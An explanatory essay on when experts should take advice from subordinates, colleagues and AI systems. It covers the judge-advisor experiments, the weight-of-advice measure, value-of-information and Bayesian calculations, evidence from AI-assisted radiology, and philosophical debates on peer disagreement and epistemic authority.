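# When experts take advice from subordinates and machines

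## What taking advice means and how it is measured

Advice taking means using someone else's opinion or information to reach a decision. Psychologists study it mostly in laboratory experiments, and management researchers study it inside companies. The decision maker has the final say. The adviser, who may be a subordinate, a colleague, an outside consultant or a computer program, can only recommend. Expert decision makers often have good reason to trust their own view over the adviser's, but sometimes the adviser is right.

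On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the US Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. The forecast was far colder than at any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly. Four senior managers, including the company's head of engineering, decided what the company would tell NASA. They overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven.

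The managers heard their engineers' advice, discussed it and decided against it, though most people would say they ignored it. NASA, their customer, had also objected to the advice, so the managers' own judgement was not the only influence on the decision. Attending to advice means considering it before deciding whether to follow it. Accepting it means letting it change the decision, and overriding it means deciding against it after receiving it. An expert can override advice after weighing it carefully or without having really read it, and an outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell which happened.

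It can also be unclear what counts as following advice. In some American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receives a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a statistical risk tool. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) draws on interviews with such judges. They describe forming their own view of the case and comparing it with the recommendation, which they neither always followed nor always disregarded. Several judges who said they went by the details of the case also said they considered the recommendation. One judge deferred to the tool because the people running the pilot scheme had asked judges to do so. A count of decisions would record that judge as accepting the advice, whatever the judge thought of it.

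Asking for advice is a separate step that comes before using it. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, sorted 143 studies by whether they dealt with asking for and giving advice, with using it, or with its results. About 29% covered asking and giving, and 69% covered use. In the typical laboratory study, the experimenter shows participants advice they did not ask for. This could matter a good deal, because people may resist advice they did not request. An expert who asks for advice has already accepted that it might be useful, but a subordinate who speaks up unasked cannot assume that the expert thinks so.

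### The judge–advisor experiment

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from one design, the judge–advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The participant, called the judge, makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured advice taking with a simple experiment. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events from the past 300 years. After answering all fifteen questions, they went through them again. This time the screen showed each participant's first estimate beside an adviser's, and the participant typed a final one. The computer drew the adviser's estimate at random from 50 answers that other students had given earlier. Participants did not learn the correct dates during the experiment. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate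 than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

The standard measure of what they did with it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In Yaniv's sample question, which asks what year the Suez Canal opened, the participant first estimates 1905 and the adviser estimates 1830. If the participant then settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's estimate, so the weight is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75, or about 0.27. The weight would be 0 if the participant stayed at 1905, 0.5 if they went exactly halfway, and 1 if they switched to 1830.

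The canal opened in 1869. Staying at 1905 leaves an error of 36 years, moving to 1885 cuts it to 16, and moving halfway to the advice cuts it to less than two. The adviser was slightly less accurate than the participant, off by 39 years rather than 36, but the advice was still valuable because the two errors lay on opposite sides of the truth.

The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants gave the advice less than half the weight on average. The advice was more accurate than the participants' first estimates, with an average error of about 50 years against 56, so its quality did not justify the low weight. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each question, and these weights averaged 0.44. Giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, relative to one's own opinion, is called egocentric discounting. Proposed explanations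 include excessive self-confidence and the fact that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how far it is irrational.

Yaniv's participants lost little accuracy by discounting the advice. Seeing it cut their average error from 56 years to 45. When Yaniv recalculated the final estimates with 0.17 added to every weight, which closes the gap between 0.27 and 0.44, accuracy improved by only another 3 to 6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. He concluded that considering a second opinion at all matters more than the exact weight it gets. If that holds outside the laboratory, an expert who never considers advice loses much more accuracy than one who considers it but adjusts too little.

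### The average over many experiments

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effects from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. The usual benchmark is 50%, which is the result of averaging the two. Checks for publication bias suggested that some studies finding little movement towards the advice were missing from the literature, so the true figure may be lower.

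Information about the adviser made the clearest difference. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was of low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. This range is strikingly narrow. Advisers presented as poor still got nearly a third of the weight, hardly less than those described neutrally. And 48% may be too little for a good adviser, since someone who knows more than the decision maker may deserve well over half.

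Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age, gender or the individualism of a country's culture. When the adviser was described neutrally, participants moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones such as forecasts. Whether the advice was optional or imposed made no difference, but fewer than 5% of the studies looked at optional advice, so this is weak evidence on whether people resist advice they didn't request.

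The formula has some gaps. If the adviser and the decision maker agree, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, although agreement may well make the decision maker more confident. If the final estimate moves away from the advice, the weight is negative. Researchers usually reset negative weights to zero, which raises the average, as Bailey and colleagues point out. The formula also works only with numerical estimates, but many expert decisions, such as whether to operate or whether to grant bail, are a choice between two options.

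For a choice of this kind, researchers can record whether people switch and how their confidence changes. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or several AI systems, participants made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, both before and after the advice. They also had to identify which features of the case the AI had highlighted in its explanation. This check is useful because a weight of zero can mean that a person considered the advice and rejected it or that they never took it in.

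### What the average conceals

An average weight of 0.30 across a hundred people can arise in different ways. Each person may have moved 30% of the way toward the advice, in which case everybody is a little stubborn. Or 40 people may not have moved at all while the other 60 went halfway, in which case most people use advice about as well as the benchmark requires, and the problem is limited to those who don't use it at all.

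Real data look more like the second case than the average would suggest, though not exactly like it. Across the 450 individual answers in Yaniv's experiment, 58% had a weight of 0.3 or below, 22% had a weight of 0.7 or above, and only 20% lay in between. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, examined data from three other sets of experiments and found three peaks each time: one at 0, one at 1 and one somewhere between. They proposed treating advice taking as two steps. First the person declines the advice, adopts it whole or decides to compromise; then, only in the case of compromise, the person settles how far to move. The average weight then breaks down as follows:

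average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

Suppose 40% of people decline the advice, 5% adopt it fully, and 55% compromise, giving it an average weight of 0.4. The overall average weight is then 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27. Someone who wanted to raise it could try to get fewer people to decline the advice or get those who compromise to give it more weight, and there is no reason to think the same measures would do both.

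The largest application of this model so far is *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026. It covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but responses varied greatly between studies and between people within them. In some studies, participants declined advice more often than they compromised. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment on the distances between European capitals, they traced egocentric discounting to the second step, where people who compromised moved too little, rather than to outright refusal. Refusal explained why participants made little use of advice that was already close to their own estimate.

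Separating the steps can also change what a difference between groups means. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants gave advice more weight than German ones because they more often chose to average at all. Having an opinion of one's own also seems to affect how people use advice. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates. In several studies reviewed by Kämmer and colleagues, participants who had made no estimate beforehand likewise ended up closer to their advisers. Asking people to commit to an estimate first may therefore cause some of the discounting that the experiment measures, though experts usually have an opinion before anyone advises them.

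### Two conditions for listening

Whether experts listen to advice may depend on whether they doubt their own ability in the case at hand and whether they believe the adviser has information they lack. This doubt is different from general modesty, since a surgeon can be confident in her skill but unsure about a particular patient. If these two things matter, strengthening either the doubt or the belief should make experts pay more attention to advice, and experts who have neither should tend to override good advice as well as bad.

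The experiments above fit this claim, but only loosely. When Yaniv split his participants by the accuracy of their first estimates, the more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half 0.33. In a second experiment, with advice far from the participant's own estimate, the weights were 0.17 and 0.49. But he sorted people by how much they knew, and people who know little may not doubt their own estimates. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people gave more weight to advice from advisers who seemed to be of high quality. This finding has a similar weakness as evidence for the second condition, because a junior colleague who took a phone call that morning may have much more to add than an excellent adviser who has read the same file as the expert.

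A larger problem is that most of the participants were not experts. Kämmer and colleagues describe the typical decision maker in laboratory research as a university student or layperson who gets advice from an anonymous adviser, decides within minutes and can win a small sum. Yaniv's "more knowledgeable" participants were the half of a group of students who were better at guessing dates. One of the datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled came from 199 professionals in Chile and the Netherlands, who moved 40% of the way towards the advice, but their task was to estimate the cost of holidays and furniture.

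Experts do not necessarily discount advice in every kind of task. In the review by Kämmer and colleagues, the evidence for discounting was weaker when people chose between options than when they estimated quantities, and participants who predicted whether a share price would rise or fall relied on their advisers more than the advisers' records justified. Researchers who study managers and chief executives in the field usually ask them afterwards how much advice they sought, and have found it hard to measure how much they used.

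## What advice is worth to someone who already knows the subject

An expert who ignores advice makes a mistake only if the advice was worth something to her. Decision theorists call that worth the value of information, and measure it by how much better she can expect to do if she hears the advice before deciding. It is zero whenever she would make the same decision whatever the adviser said, even if the adviser is usually right.

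In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out a short proof, published by I. J. Good in 1967, that waiting for a message before deciding cannot lower a person's expected result. Someone who waits can pick the best action for each message, while someone who decides now has to pick one action to cover every message that might have come. The person who waits could still pick the same action every time, so her expected result is at least as good, and it is better only if some message she might receive would change what she does. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

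The proof assumes that the information is free and that getting it doesn't change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that the decision maker expects to draw the right conclusion from the message and act on it. An expert who knows that a persuasive colleague tends to talk her into things cannot assume this, and may do better not to ask. Even when all these assumptions hold, the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which rates an action partly by what it would be a sign of.

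Doctors apply the same idea to tests. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, a doctor should order a test only if the result could alter the patient's treatment. A man with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at well below 76%, so neither result changes what they do. If the pain is less typical, the chance of disease is about two-thirds, and an abnormal result raises it to 90% while a normal one lowers it to about 41%. A physician who treats whenever disease is more likely than not would treat after the abnormal result but not after the normal one. The test is equally accurate for both patients, but the physician is less sure about the second before testing.

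### When advice should change a yes-or-no decision

Suppose an expert has to answer yes or no, and the two possible errors are equally bad, so she should give whichever answer is more likely to be right. She holds her view with calibrated confidence p, meaning she is right in a share p of the cases where she feels this sure. An adviser is right with probability q, whichever answer is correct, and the adviser's errors are independent of hers.

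If she favours yes and the adviser says no, Bayes' rule gives the effect on her view. Her odds on yes were p to 1 − p. The adviser would say no with probability 1 − q if yes were correct, and with probability q if no were correct. Multiplying her odds by the ratio of these two probabilities gives:

odds on yes after the disagreement = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

These odds fall below even exactly when q is greater than p. If the adviser agrees with her, she becomes more confident but doesn't change her decision. So when q is greater than p, she always gives the adviser's answer, and she is right with probability q instead of p. When q is smaller than p, she always gives her own answer, so the advice doesn't make her more likely to be right.

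value of advice = q − p if q is greater than p, and otherwise 0

The table applies this to three pairs of values and counts what happens over 1,000 cases.

| Expert's confidence (p) | Adviser's accuracy (q) | Disagreements | Expert right | Adviser right | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 260 | 180 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 440 | 120 | 320 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 140 | 45 | 95 | 0.05 |

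In the first row, the advice is worth nothing even though the adviser is right 80% of the time and would have corrected the expert in 80 cases, because she cannot tell which cases those are. If she gave way at every disagreement, she would correct 80 errors and make 180 new ones. A disagreement should still lower her confidence from 90% to 69%. If she had a third option, such as ordering another test before deciding, that drop might be enough to make her take it, and the advice would then be worth something.

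In the second row the adviser is the same and the expert is less sure. In the third she is as sure as before, but the adviser is better. These are the two conditions for listening from the previous section. Doubt about the case lowers p. Side information (relevant facts the adviser has and the expert lacks) raises q. For example, a junior colleague who has read only the same file might be right 80% of the time, and 95% of the time after also speaking to the patient's family. In this simple case, the value of the advice depends only on p and q. But the expert acts on her estimates of these numbers, so if she feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time, she will turn down advice worth 0.2.

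An expert's accuracy and her adviser's both vary from case to case, so averages can mislead. The value of the advice depends on how well the adviser does on the cases she finds difficult. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time overall. She is 97.5% sure in four-fifths of her cases and 60% sure in the rest. An adviser who is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case adds nothing in the first kind but would raise her accuracy by 20 percentage points in the second. By listening only when in doubt, she would raise her overall accuracy from 90% to 94%. But if the adviser finds the same cases hard, and is right in 85% of her easy cases and 60% of her difficult ones, the advice is worth nothing to her, even though the adviser's overall accuracy is still 80%.

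### Unequal costs and several advisers

The requirement that q be greater than p holds only when the two errors are equally bad, and often they aren't. The primer on diagnostic tests describes a patient with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, who is allergic to the contrast agent used in the definitive test. Many physicians would treat such a patient even if the chance of a clot were only 5 to 10%.

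Suppose a physician treats patients for a clot when the chance of one is above 10%, and she puts this patient's chance at 3%. A colleague who is right 80% of the time thinks there is a clot. This raises her odds from 3:97 to 12:97, a chance of 11%, so she should now treat the patient, even though her colleague is much less reliable than she is. The same reasoning applies to the decision to launch Challenger. A needless delay does far less harm than the loss of a crew, so even a manager who is fairly sure that the seals will hold may have good reason to follow an engineer who is less often right.

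The adviser's accuracy must also be the same whichever answer is correct. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, an adviser who calls everybody healthy is right 99.9% of the time. That is higher than almost any expert's confidence, but the advice is worthless because it never varies. For rare conditions, the expert needs to know separately how often the adviser detects the disease and how often the adviser raises a false alarm.

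Two advisers can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. An expert who is 90% sure should overrule a single adviser who is right 80% of the time. But if two such advisers, working independently, both disagree with her, the odds that she is right fall from 9:1 to 9:16, and she should change her mind. Over 1,000 cases, they will both disagree with her 100 times on average. They will be right in 64 of those cases and she will be right in 36, so deferring to them when they both disagree raises her accuracy from 90% to 92.8%.

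Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that when people judge independently between two options that are equally likely at the outset, the most accurate procedure is a weighted vote. Each person's weight is proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right, log(p/(1 − p)). In one of their examples, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Letting one of the best two decide gives 90% accuracy, and a simple majority vote gives 87.7%. The weighted vote gives 92.7%, because the three weaker members break the tie when the two stronger ones disagree. But in a group of three who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best member should decide alone, since the other two together carry too little weight to overrule her.

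*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) identifies independence as the truly restrictive assumption behind this rule. Advice from two subordinates who have talked to each other or read the same memo may be worth little more than advice from one.

### The cost of attention

An expert has to spend time reading advice and thinking about it. If that time is worth c, measured in the same units as the value of the advice, she should attend to the advice only when q − p is greater than c. The expert in the earlier example is in doubt in a fifth of her cases, and her adviser is right 80% of the time whether or not she is in doubt. If each recommendation takes time worth 0.05 to read, reading all of them takes more than the 0.04 per case that she gains. Reading them only when in doubt takes an average of 0.01 per case and brings the whole gain, so she is right to ignore the other four recommendations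 out of five.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives the same kind of rule for medical tests that carry risks. The doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below one threshold, and should treat without testing when it is above a second, higher threshold. The test is worth its risks only between these thresholds, where the doctor is unsure enough that the result could change the decision.

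Economists call the general approach rational inattention. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a decision maker who maximises the expected payoff minus the mental effort of processing information, which grows with the amount of uncertainty the information removes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist with a prediction tool. She cannot redesign the tool to make it easier to read, so she must either make the effort to work through its output or fall back on her usual rule. Someone short of time may also accept the advice without checking it. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites work which finds that people accept AI predictions partly because checking them takes more effort than agreeing.

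An expert has to decide whether to listen to advice before she knows what it contains. A subordinate may know a fact that would settle the matter, but if the expert does not suspect this, reading the memo will not seem worth her time. The second condition for listening therefore concerns what she believes the adviser knows. She will give a good adviser no more attention than a bad one if she wrongly thinks the good one is only repeating what is in the file.

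Advice can also affect how much work she does herself. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather, which takes effort. It finds that the advice can make the final decision worse by changing how much the person gathers. The person may still be better off once the saved effort is counted, but a patient or client who bears only the result would not. In an earlier model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, however, machine predictions never lowered the quality of decisions. That model had two possible states, two possible actions and a particular assumption about how much effort information takes.

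### Why a worse adviser can still improve an estimate

When the answer is a number, the expert can adjust her estimate slightly rather than either keep it or abandon it. Almost any advice then changes her decision a little, and she can gain from an adviser who is clearly worse than she is.

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out how far she should move. They assume that both estimates scatter around the truth with independent, normally distributed errors, and that neither person tends to guess too high or too low. The size of a person's errors is their variance, the average squared distance from the truth, and precision is one divided by the variance. If m is the adviser's error variance divided by the expert's, then:

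best weight of advice = 1/(1 + m)

remaining error variance = m/(1 + m) × the expert's own

If the expert and her adviser are equally precise, m is 1, the best weight for the advice is 50%, and her error variance halves. If the adviser is only a third as precise as she is, m is 3, the best weight is 25%, and her error variance falls by a quarter. Simply averaging the two estimates would gain her nothing in this case, and would make her estimate less accurate if the adviser were any less precise. With the best weight, even an adviser a ninth as precise as she is reduces the variance by a tenth.

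*Context of advice*, a review of research on egocentric discounting, points out that a weight of 50% is correct only when the advice is exactly as reliable as the person's own estimate. An expert who moves a quarter of the way towards a much less precise junior may be giving the advice the right weight. To show from laboratory results that she underweights it, a researcher would need to know how accurate both of them are.

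She will rarely know the true value of m, but she still gains from advice when she gives it too little weight. Any weight above zero and below twice the best one leaves her more accurate than ignoring the advice. If she is only as precise as her adviser but thinks she is three times as precise, she gives the advice a weight of 25% instead of 50%. Her error variance still falls by 37.5%, compared with 50% at the best weight. This fits Yaniv's finding that his participants lost little by moving too short a distance toward the advice. Trusting a poor adviser too much is more dangerous. If the adviser is a third as precise as she is and she gets the comparison backwards, she gives the advice a weight of 75%, and her error variance rises by three-quarters.

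The result weakens if the two people share a bias. If both estimates of a building's cost are too low because they omit the same item, averaging them won't correct the error, whatever the weights. A better estimate also doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the only question is whether the building will come in under budget, the expert faces the yes-or-no case again, and a small correction matters only when the estimate is close to the limit.

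### What advice adds to the expert's own knowledge

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a definition that covers both kinds of decision. The value of any information is the amount by which its best possible use lowers the expected loss, compared with having no information beyond general background knowledge. If H is what the expert knows and A is the advice, the marginal value of the advice is:

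v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The value of advice to an expert is the value of having both the advice and her own information, minus the value of her own information alone. In the yes-or-no case, this is either q − p or zero. It can differ greatly from v(A), the value of the advice to someone with no other information. A program that reads X-rays well may be very useful to a person who cannot read them, but add almost nothing for a radiologist who sees the same features in the same image.

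Amin and colleagues prove that the marginal value of advice falls as the expert's own precision rises, if errors are normally distributed, the loss is the squared error, and the overlap between what the expert and the adviser know stays fixed. Suppose, for example, that they share no information, and that background knowledge and the adviser's signal each have a precision of 1. If the expert's own signal also has a precision of 1, the advice cuts her expected squared error from 1/2 to 1/3, a gain of about 0.17. If her signal has a precision of 4, the same advice cuts it from 1/5 to 1/6, a gain of about 0.03. The more precise expert gains a fifth as much because she had less error left to remove.

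Advice does not always matter less to those who know more, as a medical example from Amin and colleagues shows. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. Among a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 healthy people, so a patient she flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill, as does a patient flagged by the system. If the treatment is too harsh to give on those odds, neither flag has any value alone.

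If the doctor and the system make their errors independently, however, they will both flag 490 of the ill patients and only about 100 of the healthy ones. A patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of having the disease, which could well justify treatment. The system's flag is useful here only because the doctor can combine it with her own, so it would not help a doctor who knew nothing. The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the system flagged exactly the same people as the doctor, a second flag would leave the chance at 6.5%.

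Amin and colleagues show that the ratio of the value advice adds for the expert to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. Testing an adviser alone is therefore a poor way to predict how much the adviser will help a particular expert. An adviser may improve only at things the expert already does well.

Evidence from radiology only partly supports the idea that experts gain less from advice. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, found that trainees and non-specialists generally gained more accuracy from AI assistance than experienced specialists did. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports several studies with the same pattern, although many had only one reader at a given level of experience. But *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study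 of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, found that neither years of experience nor specialist training in chest imaging reliably predicted who would gain. Years of experience are at best a rough guide to how precise a reader's own judgment is. All of these studies also measure what readers gained in practice, which depends on both what the advice could have added and how they used it.

Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some related measures of loss, an expert's gain from advice equals the marginal value of the advice minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. When the penalty exceeds the value, she does worse with the advice than without it. Good's theorem rules this out only by assuming that she will use the advice correctly.

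Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate the marginal value of advice using past cases with known outcomes. They train one statistical model to predict the outcome from people's decisions alone, and another to predict it from those decisions together with the advice. They then compare the payoffs that an ideal decision maker would get by acting on each set of predictions. In their experiment with crowdsourced participants, AI assistance improved decisions more when, by this measure, the AI model provided more information beyond what human decisions already contained. Because the method infers what an expert knows from her decisions, it can't distinguish a fact she knew but didn't use from one she never knew.

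## What a rational expert should do when an adviser disagrees

The calculations in the previous section require figures for how accurate the expert and her adviser are. When a colleague contradicts her, she seldom has such figures, and the disagreement may itself be a reason to revise her guesses about their accuracy. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, disagree about how much the disagreement should change her mind.

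### Two reasons to defer

*Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (Hall 2004) distinguishes two reasons for deferring to someone. A database expert deserves deference because they have more evidence, and an analyst expert because they are better at judging what the evidence supports. A nurse who sat with a patient all night may be a database expert for a hospital consultant. A colleague who is better at reading scans may be an analyst expert, even if he has seen only the scans the consultant has seen.

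Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns a similar distinction into two rules. Suppose a man lets a weather forecaster settle what he believes about the weather, so that when she puts the chance of rain at 60%, he does too. Elga calls this treating her as an expert, and it means deferring to both her information and her judgement. Now suppose the man has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't copy her figure, but he can still rely on her judgement by believing what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru. If P is his probability, P′ is hers, H is the claim and X is what he knows and she doesn't, the rules are:

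expert: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

guru: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Elga thinks hardly anyone deserves complete deference of either kind. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, the man should conclude that she had gone mad.

Neither rule fits many cases in which an expert hears from a subordinate, because the subordinate has information she lacks but she trusts her own judgement more than his. Her best option is to ask for the information and judge it herself. If she hears only his conclusion, she has to infer the facts that might have led him to it. When a junior doctor who almost never recommends surgery does recommend it, he has probably seen something alarming, and the consultant should find out what it was even if she wouldn't trust him to decide on the operation.

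The two conditions for listening roughly match Hall's two reasons. Believing that the adviser has side information is a reason to treat him as a database expert. Doubting one's own ability in the case is only part of a reason to treat him as an analyst expert, since he may find the case just as hard.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have argued most about cases where neither reason applies. They call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's best-known example, from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works out in her head that each person owes $43. Another, who is just as good at mental arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and consider $45 about as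 likely.

Elga defends the same answer, which he calls the equal weight view. If she thought before they did the sum that she and her friend were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, she should still think so once they disagree. The formula in the previous section gives the same result for a yes-or-no question, since the odds are even when p equals q.

Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of races between two horses. They start out thinking they are equally good at it, and nobody tells them who won. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is entitled to be 70% confident in her own answer. If the races are independent, after 20 disagreements she should be about 95% sure that she has been right more often than her friend. She would then have grounds for thinking herself the better judge without having checked any of the results. Elga finds this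 absurd and concludes that she was never entitled to be 70% confident.

Thomas Kelly took the opposite side in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). As Elga reports his position, the two people are not really in the same position, because at most one of them has judged the evidence correctly. If the bill does come to $43 each, the arithmetic supports that answer as strongly after the disagreement as before it. The friend who added correctly may keep that answer, and the other should change her mind.

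Kelly's view is hard to apply at the table. The friend who got $45 also thinks the arithmetic supports her, so if both friends try to follow Kelly's view, both will keep their answers. A defender can reply that people often misapply good rules, and that a mistake in addition doesn't make the right answer less justified. This may be correct about what the evidence supports, but it gives an expert no way to find out whether she made the mistake.

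*Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2010) describes a problem for the equal weight view too. Suppose the evidence makes a claim only 20% likely, but one person has carelessly arrived at 70% and a peer at 90%. If they follow the rule and split the difference at 80%, their new figure is no better supported than the two they started with. Kelly therefore argued for counting both the original evidence and the peer's opinion. In the restaurant, the friend who correctly got $43 would lose some confidence but might still favour her own answer. How much she should lose depends on how strong the original evidence was, which is what the two friends disagree about.

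In another version of the bill, one person works out that each share of a modest dinner is $28, and her friend says $280. It would be silly for her to think the two answers equally likely, and Elga argues that equal weight doesn't require her to. Before doing the sum, she would have thought that if they disagreed and her friend's answer struck her as insane, the friend was probably wrong. If this happens, she should rely on that earlier judgment. If she then learns that her friend finds $28 equally insane, and that each of them has been wrong in about half of such standoffs, she should go back to even odds.

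An expert may therefore give weight to her sense that a recommendation is absurd, but only in proportion to how reliable that sense has been. If many recommendations that she found absurd later proved right, her reaction to the next one is poor evidence against it.

Elga's full rule also covers advisers who are better or worse than the expert they advise. After a disagreement, the expert's confidence that she is right should equal the chance she would have given beforehand of being right if they disagreed. The expert in the earlier table who is right 90% of the time, with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, should therefore be 69% confident, however convincing her reasoning feels.

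The number of peers who disagree also matters. Elga argues that if 99 peers have studied a question and reached their views independently, an expert should give her own view no more than a hundredth of the total weight, even if she studied the question carefully. If all 99 got the same answer to a sum and she got a different one, she would be foolish to insist on hers.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

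Disagreement can lower an expert's confidence without teaching her anything about the subject. In Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), for example, a hospital doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes a drug, and a nurse then reminds her that she has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor has learned nothing new about the patient, and the symptoms support the diagnosis as well as before. But she now has reason to doubt that she read them properly, so she should recheck her reasoning.

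Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. An expert gets this kind of evidence when she disagrees with a peer who has the same patient file. If she disagrees with a subordinate who has also spoken to the patient, the disagreement may be evidence about the patient as well, and she often can't tell how much of each she is getting. She may reread her notes, find no mistake and dismiss him, when the problem was that the notes left something out.

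Both Christensen and Elga hold that she must assess the adviser independently of the disputed question. Otherwise she could reason that the answer is yes, that the adviser said no, and that he is therefore unreliable on this matter. She could then dismiss any disagreement, even when she was wrong. For example, a manager judging an engineer who opposes a launch may count it against him that his warnings about earlier launches proved groundless, but not that he is being overcautious about this one, because that is what they disagree about.

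To set the disputed reasoning aside, the expert leaves out the steps that led her to her own conclusion. She can still consider the adviser's training, his record, how tired he is and how confident he sounds. She doesn't have to remember a time before she had a view. Elga compares this to asking what someone thinks of a celebrity, leaving aside what the tabloids say.

The test becomes much harder to apply when a dispute is part of a larger one. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Even after setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too and doesn't count her as a peer. Elga accepts this result, because without it people would have to suspend judgement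 on nearly every controversial question. He also allows that if a friend has been wrong often enough on related matters, the friend's disagreement should make Ann more confident.

This requirement can fail when experts share a mistaken approach. A doctor whose school of medicine is wrong about many questions can set aside the one in dispute, as required, and still dismiss an outsider because she thinks he is wrong about the rest. A track record that both sides accept, such as how many patients recovered, would help her more than her own judgment of his views.

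Christensen has doubts about his own side of this debate, which philosophers call conciliationism. Steadfasters, on the other side, think a person may stand firm. In an interview with 3:16, a philosophy website, he admits he is less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He also suspects he is a bit more confident in it than the view itself allows.

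### When an authority's judgement should replace one's own

The debate about peers assumes that the expert will weigh the adviser's opinion against her own. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when the adviser is a real authority, the expert should instead adopt the authority's belief, which then replaces her own reasons. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that on this view the expert still has her old reasons, but they play no part in the decision. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that he is in a hurry, but he doesn't weigh the hurry against the law. Arnon Keren has defended a related view, that trusting a speaker means giving up some precautions against the speaker being wrong.

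The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the expert in the earlier table knows that she is right 60% of the time and her adviser 80%. In 1,000 cases they disagree 440 times. If she always defers, she is right in 800 cases. If she weighs his opinion against her own impression and sides with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she is right in only 700. Overruling him without a special reason therefore makes her less accurate on average.

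Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash next. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats settle on always choosing green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if the order is random. People do worse because they try to predict the exceptions.

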